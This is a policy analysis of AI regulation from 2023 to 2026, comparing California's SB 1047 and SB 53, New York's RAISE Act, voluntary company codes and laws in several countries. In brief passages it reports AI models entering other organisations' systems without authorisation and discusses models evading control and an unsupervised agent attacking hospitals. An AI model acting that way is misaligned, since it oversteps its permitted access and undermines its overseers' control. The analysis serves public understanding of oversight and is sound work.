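Hawley raised the danger of capture in 2023, and it remains the most common objection to licensing. Fixed compliance costs weigh more heavily on smaller companies. If complying costs $20 million a year, that is 4% of revenue for a company earning $500 million and 0.1% for one earning $20 billion. A legislature can reduce this burden by exempting small firms, but that does little for a medium-sized company about to outgrow the exemption. The 2023 framework would also have imposed strict conflict-of-interest rules on the regulator's staff, but an agency is hard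 to keep independent when most of the people who understand its subject have worked for the companies it licenses.

### California's first attempt

State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It applied to models that had taken more than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million to train. Early versions came close to a licensing scheme because developers would have had to certify their compliance to a new state agency under penalty of perjury, though no official had to approve a release.

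Amendments in August 2024 removed the agency and the perjury clause. They also let the attorney general seek most penalties only where harm had occurred or was imminent. Developers still had to take reasonable care to prevent "critical harms", write a safety plan, hire outside auditors and be able to shut a model down completely. They could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

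The dispute over the bill is some evidence against the capture argument, because more large companies should have supported it if licensing-style rules simply served their interests. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Anthropic, which had obtained several of the amendments, concluded that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, and Elon Musk supported it. Altman had also changed position by May 2025, when he told a Senate committee that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous.

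Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that it regulated only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a false sense of security, and that it ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. Newsom then asked a group of experts to advise on frontier models. Their June 2025 report recommended transparency about companies' safety practices, whistleblower protections and a system for reporting incidents.

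### What became law

Exactly a year after the veto, Newsom signed Wiener's second bill, SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. It also covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its main duties fall only on developers with revenue above $500 million. Newsom's complaint about size therefore applied to SB 53 at least as much as to SB 1047, but SB 53's duties were lighter. Large developers must publish a safety framework, follow it, publish a report with each new model and tell the state about serious incidents. An earlier version would have required outside audits from 2030, but legislators dropped that requirement.

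New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. That version was closer to SB 1047 because it prohibited the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after legislators agreed to rewrite it along the lines of SB 53. The rewrite removed the prohibition, adopted California's definition of catastrophic risk and cut the maximum fines to $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations. It kept a shorter deadline for incident reports than California's and added an office in the state's financial regulator. The law applies from January 2027.

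| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (in force) | RAISE Act as passed in June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths or injuries | "Mass casualties", with no number | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured | 100 or more people killed or seriously injured |
| Damage | At least $500 million | More than $1 billion | At least $1 billion |
| Main causes covered | Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; cyberattacks on critical infrastructure; crimes by a model with little supervision | The same types of weapon; cyberattacks or serious crimes by an unsupervised model; a model evading control | The same types of weapon; crimes by an unsupervised model |
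| Must the developer hold back a dangerous model? | Yes | Only if its own framework requires it | Yes |
| Deadline for incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of the training compute, 30% for a repeat | $1 million per violation | $10 million, $30 million for a repeat |

### Do the duties depend on the deaths and dollars?

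Suppose an AI agent, acting without supervision, runs a ransomware attack that costs 300 hospitals $2.5 million each. The $750 million in damage would make the attack a critical harm under SB 1047, but it would not meet California's current threshold unless more than 50 patients also died or were seriously injured.

The example is less important than it looks, because computing power and revenue determine who must comply, not the figures in the definition of catastrophic risk. The definition matters more once a company is covered, since the safety framework, risk assessments and whistleblower protections all concern catastrophic risk. A developer must explain how it tests for that risk and may not make materially false or misleading statements about it. But the developer sets its own thresholds for when a model has become dangerous, and no official has to agree that they correspond to 50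 deaths.

SB 53 therefore passes the first two questions of the test and mostly fails the last. Legislators could have replaced 50 deaths with 10,000 wrongful job rejections and kept the published framework, the reports and the fines. SB 1047 does a little better, because a duty to be able to shut a model down makes sense mainly as a protection against losing control of it.

The definition also excludes harms that have already happened. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that in 2026 Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its models had entered other organisations' systems without authorisation, and that Meta and OpenAI disclosed similar testing incidents. Most of the incidents that must be reported under SB 53 involve a death, a bodily injury or a sign of increased catastrophic risk. A break-in that injured nobody would probably not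 qualify, although officials could learn a good deal from it about how well companies control their models.

### Company practice written into statute

California's SB 53 drew on what developers were already doing voluntarily. Its findings state that leading developers had voluntarily adopted published safety frameworks, but that not all of them reported enough. Anthropic endorsed the bill, saying it would formalise what it and many others already did. Anthropic had published its framework in September 2023, OpenAI in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024.

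| Voluntary practice | In SB 53? |
|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework (Seoul, and earlier company policies) | Yes, and the developer must follow it |
| Report a new model's abilities and limits (White House) | Yes, for each new frontier model |
| Protect model weights (White House) | Yes, the framework must describe how |
| Use outside testers (White House, Seoul) | Partly: the developer must disclose how far it used them |
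| Mark AI-generated content (White House) | No, though a separate California law covers it |
| Look for bias and discrimination (White House) | No |
| Stop if the risks cannot be reduced (Seoul) | No general duty |

The companies also measured catastrophe in deaths and dollars before legislators did. Anthropic's 2023 policy gave thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage as examples, and OpenAI's framework used a similar dollar figure. The states chose much lower figures, so California asks companies to consider disasters that cause a hundredth or less of the financial damage they had planned for. This changed the definition of the harm within an instrument the companies had designed.

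SB 53 requires companies to report incidents to a state agency by a deadline and fines them for violations, neither of which was in the voluntary codes. Legislators copied the codes' documentation requirements fairly closely but left out the Seoul promise to stop. A company may still make that promise in its own framework, and the law would then hold it to the promise until it published a revised framework with its reasons for the change. OpenAI had already written in April 2025 that it might adjust its safeguards if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable ones.

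### Did companies keep their promises?

The most systematic evidence comes from *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which scored 16 companies on what they had disclosed about their commitments. The average score was 53%, and OpenAI had the highest, 83%. On protecting model weights, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. These scores measure disclosure, so a company that kept its excellent security secret would score badly. They show that outsiders often could not tell whether a company had kept its commitments, which is a serious defect in a code that relies on reputation.

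The companies that made commitments at the Seoul summit had until February 2025 to publish their frameworks. In March, the evaluation group METR counted twelve companies with such policies, including some that had joined after the summit. A company that meets the publication deadline can still fall short later. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 but did not publish the accompanying safety document until weeks later. Sixty British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitment, which the company denied.

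Disputes over whether a company followed its own safety framework matter more under a statute, but they are not always easier to settle. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing a coding model without safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI replied that the framework did not require them in that case and that its wording was ambiguous. Ambiguous wording in a voluntary code is embarrassing, but under SB 53 the wording a company chose for its own framework may decide whether it has broken the law.

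None of this evidence addresses whether the commitments prevented any harm. The 2026 disclosures do show that companies that had made voluntary commitments could still lose track of what their models were doing. There might have been more such incidents without the commitments.

### The licence returns

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft that would override state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reported that the override would apply to laws on AI development and that four leading laboratories would be audited twice a year. House Democrats rejected the draft within hours. The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, followed in July. Restrepo's *The FRONTIER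 Act Explained* (2026) describes it as potentially the first comprehensive federal framework for the most capable models.

Stan (2026), citing Reuters, reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that in September Senate negotiators were considering a duty of care for AI companies and a federal power to block unsafe models, again in exchange for overriding state laws. Such a power resembles a licensing system in which officials act only when they object to a model.

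On the morning of 29 September, Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the talks had stalled and that it was unclear whether senators would even introduce a bipartisan bill before the election. Later that day, six companies signed a new voluntary code, the Accord on Super Intelligence, at the White House.

The accord asks companies to adopt internal controls, a team to check the controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee all three. It mentions cyber, biological and chemical dangers and models that hack systems in unintended ways, so President Trump and the companies were responding to the year's incidents. But every layer except the internal controls would suit any harm, including accounting fraud. The accord is mostly enterprise risk management, one of Kaminski's four models. Trump called it "morally binding", and *Trump's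 AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) notes that it refers only vaguely to future laws.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed the accord but called it only a start. Two months later he proposed legislation. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) lists five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in the laboratories, limits on AI's role in building its successors, and pacing the frontier. Amodei also names harms, including cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control over a model. He opposes a general pause because he considers it neither feasible nor desirable.

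The plan is stricter than anything in SB 53. Agencies, or private testers they license, would check models for biological, cyber, loss-of-control and national security dangers, and the government could block a release or an internal training run. Parekh (2026), in the technology industry newsletter *AI*, calls the combination "something close to a license to train". Amodei had considered limiting the computing power that companies use for research, but now prefers to block models that reach a dangerous ability without matching safeguards.

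That choice ties the instrument more closely to harm than Altman's choice did in 2023. A regulator worried about biased hiring could not use a threshold for help with biological weapons. Amodei's proposal is still an outline, and much depends on who sets the thresholds. The proposed wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model may be used to help build the next one is less closely tied to any particular harm, but it would give evaluators time to look for harms.

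David Sacks, a co-chair of the president's science and technology council, called the plan "regulatory capture". *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports his argument that large laboratories can absorb the fixed costs, especially if they sell a single family of models, while the many firms that build small custom models cannot. This is a fair objection to a law that covers those firms. Amodei's principles are for frontier models, so the objection depends on whether a later bill would extend to small models built from larger ones.

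In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that competition makes AI more dangerous but objects that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. That is a good reason to have someone other than Anthropic write the thresholds, but it does not show that a government should do without them. On the day Amodei's essay appeared, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman called for shared limits on how far AI may surpass people, but proposed no government role or enforcement.

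By early December Congress had passed none of this. Democrats will control both houses from January 2027, and Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) reported that Cantwell, a leading Democrat on technology, had already proposed a federal testing role. The president could still veto any bill, a constraint that *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (Londono, 2026) treats as an opportunity for lighter rules.

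### Delay, preparation or form

The dates give little reason to blame the voluntary codes for the lack of a federal law. Hawley and Blumenthal proposed their licence after the White House commitments, and the Senate talks of 2026 had stalled before the companies signed the accord. The accord may still delay a law, since Sacks presented it as proof that companies were accepting responsibility, and a president who does not want a law can point to it. Canada's stopgap also lasted longer than its bill, though the bill had many other problems.

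There is better evidence that the codes prepared the way for state law. Legislators could read real safety frameworks before they required them, and companies that already had one faced little new cost, which is the reason Anthropic gave for its support of SB 53. The theory of policy sequencing predicts roughly this pattern. But the veto of SB 1047 and the experts' report also shaped SB 53, and nobody can say whether it would have passed without the codes.

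The voluntary codes mainly influenced the form of the law. SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act require companies to write, publish and follow their own safety plans, as leading companies had been doing since 2023. This is not yet lock-in, since the stricter alternative, SB 1047, failed because of industry opposition and Newsom's objections, and there is no sign that the difficulty of abandoning the codes played a part. California can also revise its choice, as a state department must recommend updates to the law's definitions every year from 2027.

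The White House list of 2023 included bias and discrimination, harms that people were already experiencing. The state laws kept the same instrument but narrowed its purpose to preventing catastrophes, most of which are still only predicted. Neither the codes nor the statutes gave an official the power to stop a release, so in late 2026 Congress was still debating the power that Altman had proposed in 2023.

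## Comparing countries, and laws that began from a named harm

Britain, Australia, South Korea and China were regulating AI in the same years as the United States, and each started with a different instrument. British ministers issued non-binding principles, Australia published a voluntary standard, South Korea passed a broad statute, and China required official checks before companies could offer certain AI services to the public. Several governments have also passed short laws against a single harm, most often fake sexual images. These laws give some idea of what happens when legislators begin with the harm.

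### Britain's principles

The UK Government's *Establishing a pro-innovation approach to regulating AI* (2022) proposed principles that existing regulators would apply without a new statute. Ministers planned to ask those regulators to try guidance or voluntary measures first.

The following March, the UK Government's white paper *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023) kept this plan and settled on five principles: safety, transparency, fairness, accountability, and a way to contest decisions. Ministers expected to require regulators by law to consider the principles, once Parliament had time to legislate, but would drop the idea if the principles worked without a legal duty. They refused to assign risk levels to whole sectors or technologies, noting that even in critical infrastructure, an AI program that spots scratches on machinery poses little risk.

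The white paper also contains an "initial assessment" of AI's risks, illustrated with six kinds of hypothetical harm. In one, a lender's software offers people different terms according to their race or gender. These are sensible examples, but ministers published them eight months after proposing the instrument. The consultation then asked whether the principles would cover the risks, although ministers had already chosen the instrument.

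Ministers described another problem in more detail. Companies had complained of overlapping and uncoordinated rules, and the white paper gives the example of a fictional insurer that has to consult data protection, equality, consumer and financial law before setting its prices. This burden is real, so it defines the problem better than a bare complaint that no framework exists. But the example is about the company's difficulty. It hardly mentions customers who pay too much because of their race, and the principles gave those customers no new rights.

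By the three-question test, the white paper named harms but created no duties that could depend on them, and its five principles would have suited almost any other list of harms. Ministers were fairly open about this. They wanted an arrangement they could change as they learned more, much as Collingridge recommended.

In its response to the consultation, the UK Government kept the principles and sorted the dangers into societal harms, misuse and AI that acts on its own. One weakness of the approach, according to Haynes Boone's *Publication of UK Government's Response to 2023 White Paper on AI Regulation*, is that a general-purpose system might not fall within any single regulator's remit.

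Labour won the July 2024 election and promised an AI law. *Labour's plans for AI regulation in the King's speech*, by Deniston, Edwards and Bond, describes the pledge to place requirements on AI developers, which ministers intended to apply to the most powerful models. One witness complained to a UK Parliament committee that the government had described the bill's scope as "tomorrow's models, not today's" and had reportedly delayed the consultation. Ministers then put the bill off for at least a year so that it could cover more, including copyright, according to Tech Monitor's *UK defers AI regulation bill*. Canada had also lost time by tying its AI rules to a disputed reform in another field.

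The King's Speech of May 2026, which set out the government's plans for new laws, did not mention an AI bill. DLA Piper's *The King's Speech 2026* (2026) found AI measures in other bills, including one on police use of facial recognition and one that would let companies test products in controlled environments.

The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that autumn that he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". His reason was a weaker objection to instrument-first lawmaking than that remark suggests. Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, reported his argument that copyright law already makes it illegal to develop a frontier language model in Britain. John Buyers, a lawyer whom Breese quotes, thought this overstated the law, since a developer who copies books without permission risks a lawsuit but is not forbidden to train a model. Copyright also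 addresses a different harm, because a developer who had paid for every book could lawfully train a model that nobody could control.

Others want a much larger law. In *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (September 2026), the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for risk levels, bans on some uses, prior approval for others and a single regulator. The committee objected that British law relies on statutes for particular harms and sectors, which leave gaps between them. It also pointed out that these statutes mostly apply when somebody uses a system, so the burden falls on users instead of designers, and that regulators have no power to test a system before release.

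On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed that the G20 countries agree a "Manchester Compact" in 2027. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) describes the danger he has in mind as AI that improves itself without human direction, in ways that people might not be able to control. The compact would cover human control, openness about risks, independent checks and beneficial use. *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (Business Quarter, 2026) reported that Burnham wants common international principles before a British bill, for which the government has no timetable.

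Three prime ministers from two parties have now governed with the 2023 principles, and none has created the legal duty that ministers then expected to add. Lock-in probably doesn't explain this, because hardly anyone's livelihood depends on the principles and ministers could withdraw them quickly. A government can more easily put off a decision when its existing instrument costs little and offends few people. Collingridge was right that early instruments should be easy to correct, but that only helps if someone wants to correct them.

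### Australia's guardrails

The Australian government consulted the public on AI in 2023 and published a voluntary safety standard in September 2024. The standard had ten "guardrails" for companies, such as testing their systems and keeping records. At the same time, the government published a proposal to make a nearly identical list compulsory in high-risk settings. According to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, the proposal covered developers and deployers and focused on testing, transparency and accountability.

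The proposal defined high risk by listing kinds of damage to consider, including damage to people's rights, health or legal position and to society as a whole. Officials asked for views on that definition, and on whether to amend existing laws, pass a framework law or write a single AI Act. They had therefore drafted the duties before settling who would owe them. This was more careful than Canada's approach, because the public could debate the definition before Parliament saw a bill. However, the ten guardrails would have looked much the same whichever harms had come first in the consultation.

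In August 2025 the Productivity Commission, the Australian government's economic advisory body, recommended pausing the compulsory guardrails until reviews of existing law had shown where the gaps were. This is close to the textbook order of defining the problem before choosing the instrument. In December ministers published a National AI Plan that relied on existing laws and stepped back from the tougher rules, according to Reuters' *Australia rolls out AI roadmap, steps back from tougher rules* (2025). The law firm MinterEllison told business leaders in its briefing *Australia introduces a national AI plan* that there would be no standalone AI Act and that the guardrails would not become compulsory.

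Accounts differ on how final this was. Goldenfein, Parker and Weatherall (2025), in *Australia's national AI plan has just been released*, called it "a major reversal", while Johnson (2025), in *Mandatory AI guardrails put 'on hold' with the release of national plan*, described work on the guardrails as paused. Goldenfein and colleagues reported the government's view that it could deal with specific AI harms through minor changes. IAPP's *Australia unveils AI policy roadmap* reports that a new AI Safety Institute will monitor and test AI systems and share information about harms. If the institute finds a harm that existing law doesn't cover, the guardrails might return.

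Two months before the plan, Australia had also replaced its voluntary standard with shorter voluntary guidance built around six practices. If policy sequencing worked as expected, companies that had practised the guardrails voluntarily would find a compulsory version easier to accept. Either they did not, or their acceptance was not enough to bring one about. Linsenmeier and colleagues based their order of climate policies on countries that had reached a carbon price, so they could say little about how often a country takes the first step and then stops, as Australia did.

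### South Korea's three classes

South Korea's National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act in December 2024, and it took effect on 22 January 2026. It was the second comprehensive AI law to be fully implemented, after the EU's, according to Yoo (2026) in *South Korea becomes second after EU to fully implement comprehensive AI law*. Jie (2026) reported in *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* that the Act covers three areas. The first is "high-impact" AI, which could seriously affect people's lives, safety or basic rights in listed fields such as health care, hiring and lending. The second is "high-performance" AI, meaning the most powerful models, whose developers have safety duties. The third is generative AI, and companies that offer it must tell people that they are dealing with it.

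South Korean legislators named harms in the definition of high-impact AI but left much of the detail for later. The Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* describes how the science ministry planned to supply examples, criteria and guidance on company impact assessments through a decree and guidelines. This approach resembles Canada's "high-impact" class, though the Korean statute at least lists the fields. The International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a US government guide for exporters, describes the Act as also supporting the industry, alongside basic duties on safety and transparency.

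The ministry rejected calls to suspend the duties, but *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management* (Yoo, 2025) reports that it would enforce them flexibly and pause fines during a grace period. IAPP's *South Korea's AI act designed to be all roar, no bite* cites official documents saying the grace period is intended to have an "effect identical to a regulatory moratorium". It also notes that the government renamed the National AI Committee the National AI Strategy Committee. The Stimson Center explains the grace period more favorably, as a way to limit confusion and the burden on companies. Both explanations can be true, and they will be easier to judge once the grace period ends.

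According to Eichen's *A window into South Korea's AI Basic Act*, the Act follows the EU's law and Colorado's, so it is also partly an imitation. By the time the Korean duties began, Colorado had delayed its law and the EU was negotiating a delay. Korean officials could therefore have been the first to learn whether heavier duties for a risky class of AI prevent harm. But they will learn less than they might have, because the grace period of at least a year covers the ministry's fact-finding investigations as well as its fines.

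### China's filing and security assessment

China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, published draft rules for generative AI in April 2023, less than five months after the release of ChatGPT. The final rules took effect that August. If a service could shape public opinion or mobilise people, the company must carry out a security assessment and file details of its algorithm. Companies that use AI only internally do not have to file. In practice the requirements work much like a licence. By the end of 2024 the regulator had completed filings for 302 generative AI services.

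The rules define harm largely as prohibited content. A service may not generate material that incites people to overthrow the state, undermines national unity, or promotes terrorism, ethnic hatred, violence or pornography. Providers must also guard against discrimination and respect privacy and intellectual property. In February 2024 a national standards committee turned these aims into tests, listing 31 risks in five groups. It asked companies to keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and show that at least 90% of the model's answers to a sample were acceptable. People may object to the test's purpose, but its pass mark is clearer than anything in the EU's high-risk rules.

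China's regulators had chosen the instrument and defined the harm before they needed either. Since 2018 they had required security assessments of online services that could mobilise people, and since 2022 they had required algorithm filings. Their list of forbidden content is older than both requirements. This explains much of how quickly they acted. It also makes it hard to call the case instrument-first, since an official check is a suitable way to keep forbidden content from the public.

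It suits other harms much less well. A filing system for public chatbots would not help the 58-year-old bookkeeper whom biased software rejected, because the employer uses that software internally. Rules written mainly to protect the state's authority can mention discrimination but do little for its victims.

In December 2025 the regulator published draft rules that would extend security assessments to a new harm, emotional dependence on chatbots that imitate human personalities. Providers would also have to remind users to take a break after two hours and have a person step in when a user talks of suicide. Those two duties fit the new harm well, but the regulator seems to have included the assessment mainly because it was already using it.

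### Fake intimate images

In 2023 a classmate of Elliston Berry, a 14-year-old in Texas, used AI to turn ordinary photographs of her into fake nudes, then spread them. The images stayed on Snapchat for months, until the office of Senator Ted Cruz contacted the company. In June 2024 Cruz and Senator Amy Klobuchar introduced the Take It Down Act. The House passed it 409 to 2, and President Trump signed it in May 2025.

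The Act makes it a crime to publish an intimate image of an identifiable person without consent, whether the image is real or fake. Since May 2026, platforms have also had to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request. The Act easily passes all three questions. Legislators named the harm, the duties begin when it happens, and a 48-hour removal deadline would not help with biased hiring.

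The Act covers people who publish the images and platforms that host them, but not the companies that sell software for making them. The victim usually has to find the image before anyone must remove it. Civil liberties groups object that the Act has no penalty for falsely reporting a lawful picture, so platforms may delete whatever people complain about.

Legislators can fill such gaps one at a time, as Parliament has done in English law. In 2023 it made sharing fake intimate images a crime, and in 2025 it passed an offence of creating them. The Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026) guides police on new offences that cover the tools used to generate these images.

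After users of xAI's chatbot Grok made sexualised pictures of real women and children around the start of 2026, EU legislators targeted the tools directly by adding a ban to the package of amendments that the Commission had proposed in November 2025. According to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by the Slovenian regulator AKOS, the law prohibits selling or using AI systems that generate intimate images of someone without explicit consent, or material depicting child sexual abuse. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026. Other laws must cover images already in circulation.

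Australia made it a crime to share sexual deepfakes in 2024, and South Korea made it a crime even to possess or watch them. These governments wanted to prevent much the same harm, but between them they regulated publishers, platforms, software makers and viewers. They also tended to use familiar kinds of law. The EU banned a product, while Britain and Australia created new offences. Naming the harm first ruled out some unsuitable instruments, such as a yearly report on computing power, but habit still played a large part in the final choice.

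### Companion chatbots and biased hiring

Companion chatbots are programs that act as a friend or partner. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself in February 2024 after months of conversation with a character on one of these services, and his mother sued the company that October. New York State's law of May 2025 requires operators to have a procedure for detecting talk of suicide and referring the user to a crisis service. Operators must also regularly remind users that they are not talking to a person. California's SB 243, enacted in October 2025, is similar but adds protections for children and lets injured people sue.

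The duty to refer a user to a crisis service is closely tied to the harm, more so than the duty to disclose that the chatbot is a machine, which would suit a legislature worried about fraud just as well. California's definition of a companion chatbot excludes customer service programs and some video game characters. Teenagers don't make these distinctions, and the law doesn't protect those who confide in an excluded program.

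California's legislators also weakened the bill before passing it. They removed a requirement for outside audits and a restriction on giving users rewards at unpredictable intervals, a technique that encourages people to keep using a service. On the day Governor Newsom signed the bill, he vetoed a stricter one on children's chatbots because he feared it could effectively ban minors from using them.

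New York City addressed a politically harder harm, bias by race and sex in hiring software. Its 2021 law requires employers that screen applicants with such software to have an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary and notify applicants. Council members introduced the bill in February 2020, but the city did not start enforcing the law until July 2023, after officials revised the implementing rules in response to public comments.

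*Null Compliance*, a study of the law by Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024), then checked 391 employers and found published audits from 18 of them and notices to applicants from 13. The other employers did not necessarily break the law, because its duties apply only if the software substantially assists or replaces human judgement, and employers largely decide for themselves whether theirs does. But the public could not tell whether they had complied. In December 2025 the state comptroller's auditors reported that the city agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The auditors found at least 17 possible cases among the same companies.

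### Were the named-harm laws faster and more lasting?

The best comparisons are between two laws from the same legislature, because the political system is the same for both. Australia's Parliament passed its deepfake offence within three months of the bill's introduction in June 2024, while the general AI guardrails never became a bill. South Korea's assembly acted on deepfakes in September 2024, within weeks of a scandal over images shared on Telegram. By then it had spent several years on versions of its AI Basic Act.

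The clearest comparison is within the EU, because the 2026 amendments covered both measures. The ban on nudification tools began to apply about four months after the amendments entered into force, and the duties for uses on the high-risk list begin exactly a year after the ban. The difference in timing is largely due to measurement. Under the ban, any such image made without consent is unacceptable, so companies can comply without a technical standard. A recruitment tool's error rate can't be held to zero in the same way, because some gap between groups may remain however hard the vendor tries.

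California is a counterexample. Senators introduced SB 243, on companion chatbots, and SB 53, on frontier models, in January 2025. Newsom signed them two weeks apart that autumn, and both took effect in January 2026. SB 243 responded to harm that had already happened and SB 53 to predicted catastrophes, but the legislative calendar seems to have set the pace for both. Colorado's 2024 law passed faster, in about a month, but never applied to anyone. The time until a duty binds somebody is therefore a better measure than speed of passage.

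Legislators have kept the named-harm laws so far, and where they have revisited the subject, as in England, they have mostly added to the rules. But most of these laws are less than three years old, and a law can survive without working. New York City's law also remains in force, although there is little sign that employers follow it.

The Joint Committee on Human Rights has a strong case that narrow laws leave gaps. Laws about deepfakes or chatbots don't help the bookkeeper, and legislators who wait for each harm to become a scandal will neglect the ones that never make the news. A broad law covers more on paper, but in December 2026 a woman in Sydney could report a deepfake to the police under a law written for her situation, while a rejected job applicant in Paris was still waiting for the EU's high-risk duties to apply and had to rely on ordinary discrimination law. The narrow laws have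 done better than their critics allow, because a narrow law can do more good than a broad one that doesn't yet apply.

### Twelve jurisdictions side by side

The table covers each jurisdiction's general AI law or policy and leaves out single-harm laws. For each jurisdiction, it starts with the first main instrument lawmakers proposed, even if they never enacted it.

| Jurisdiction | First instrument and year | Harm definition at that time | Instrument in December 2026 | Outcome |
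|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Risk tiers, 2021 draft | Broad: health, safety and fundamental rights | Risk tiers, with separate rules for general-purpose models | Kept, layered upon, partly postponed |
| United States (federal) | Voluntary commitments, 2023 | Broad: a mixed list, from weapons to bias | Voluntary commitments and testing | Kept |
| Colorado | Duty of care and risk programmes, 2024 | Specific: algorithmic discrimination | Notices, explanations and human review, from 2027 | Replaced |
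| California | Duty of care for the largest models, 2024 bill | Specific: "critical harms", with figures | Published safety frameworks and incident reports | Replaced, after a veto |
| New York State | Ban on releasing dangerous models, 2025 bill | Specific: "critical harm", with figures | Published safety frameworks, from 2027 | Replaced, before taking effect |
| Canada | Risk duties for "high-impact" systems, 2022 bill | Specific, but the class of systems was undefined | No general AI statute; voluntary code of 2023 | None: the bill died |
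| United Kingdom | Principles without legal force, 2022 | Broad, with hypothetical examples from 2023 | The same approach, plus narrow offences | Kept, layered upon |
| Australia | Voluntary standard, 2024 | Broad criteria for high risk | Shorter voluntary guidance | Kept, after a plan for a binding version failed |
| South Korea | Duties for three classes of AI, 2024 | Broad: life, safety and basic rights | The same duties, with fines suspended | Kept, with fines postponed |
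| China | Security assessment and filing, 2023 for generative AI | Specific: mainly prohibited content | The same, plus labelling rules | Kept, layered upon |
| Japan | Principles without legal force, 2019 | Broad values such as privacy and fairness | Voluntary guidelines and a 2025 law without penalties | Layered upon |
| Brazil | Principles, 2020 bill | Broad values | Risk tiers, in a bill the Senate approved in 2024 | Replaced, while still a bill |

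In all four replacements, lawmakers dropped the first instrument before it had bound anyone. None of the twelve has switched to a different type of duty after its first instrument began to operate. Lock-in would produce this pattern, but there are more ordinary explanations. Most of the instruments that did start to operate are voluntary, so few people have a reason to fight them, and the others are only a few years old. The United States also dropped a later, binding duty that was already in force. Trump needed only his signature to revoke Biden's order on reporting safety tests.

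More surprisingly, of the five jurisdictions that began with a specific harm, only China kept its original instrument. Three replaced theirs, and in the fifth the bill failed. Of the seven that began with a broad definition, only Brazil changed course. Taken at face value, this suggests that defining the harm well makes a law less likely to survive. A clear definition may give opponents something to attack, as it did for Polis and the Justice Department in Colorado.

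This comparison doesn't support strong conclusions. Three of the five are American states, where the same companies lobby, a governor can veto a bill and the federal government has threatened state AI laws. Four of the seven with broad definitions chose non-binding instruments. The pattern may therefore mean only that binding rules attract more opposition than advice does and have lately been hard to pass in American states.

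### Twelve rows, far fewer independent choices

A comparison like this works best when the laws developed independently, but these influenced one another. South Korea followed the EU and Colorado, parts of Colorado's first bill closely followed the EU's Act, and New York rewrote its law to resemble California's. If several governments draft risk tiers because one of them did, that is closer to one decision copied several times than to several separate decisions. Copying can also be sensible, since similar rules are cheaper to follow for a company that sells in several countries.

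The political systems differ too. A Chinese regulator can finish binding rules three months after publishing a draft, while the EU needs approval from its parliament and a large majority of its member governments. If China keeps an instrument and Colorado doesn't, the difference is at least as likely to come from how many people could object as from the instrument itself.

Some of the entries are judgements. For example, Australia's change from ten voluntary guardrails to six voluntary practices counts as keeping the instrument, because companies remained free to ignore both. Someone more interested in the content of the recommendations would call it a replacement.

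The single-harm laws are an even worse sample. Nearly all of them concern sexual images or the safety of children, where the victims are easy to picture and almost nobody will defend the harm in public. Such harms are easier both to define and to legislate against, so the speed of these laws may have little to do with whether legislators defined the harm first. The sponsors of New York City's hiring law also began with a named harm, but employers had something to lose, and the result was slow and weakly enforced. One city is thin evidence, but it suggests that the strength of the opposition matters more than how well the harm is defined.

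A better test would compare two laws on the same harm, only one of which defined the harm before choosing the regulatory instrument. Colorado's 2024 and 2026 laws on automated decisions come closest, but the first never applied and the second does not apply yet.

### Counting laws and measuring their results

AGORA, an archive of AI laws and policies run by the Georgetown research centre CSET, is much larger than a table of twelve. It holds more than 950 documents, labelled by subject, including the harms they mention and the kinds of instrument they use. A researcher could check whether laws that mention discrimination usually require audits, for example, or whether the same few instruments turn up whatever the harm. That would give evidence of how well instruments fit harms across far more laws than case studies can cover. But the labels describe only the text, so they cannot show which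 part the drafters settled first. A label for discrimination also would not show whether any of the law's duties depended on that harm.

Stanford's yearly AI Index tracks AI legislation across 75 countries, and Curl and Rozenshtein similarly count more than 1,200 American state bills. These counts show how quickly legislators have become interested in AI, but they are of little use for judging results, because a statute with suspended fines counts the same as one that officials enforce.

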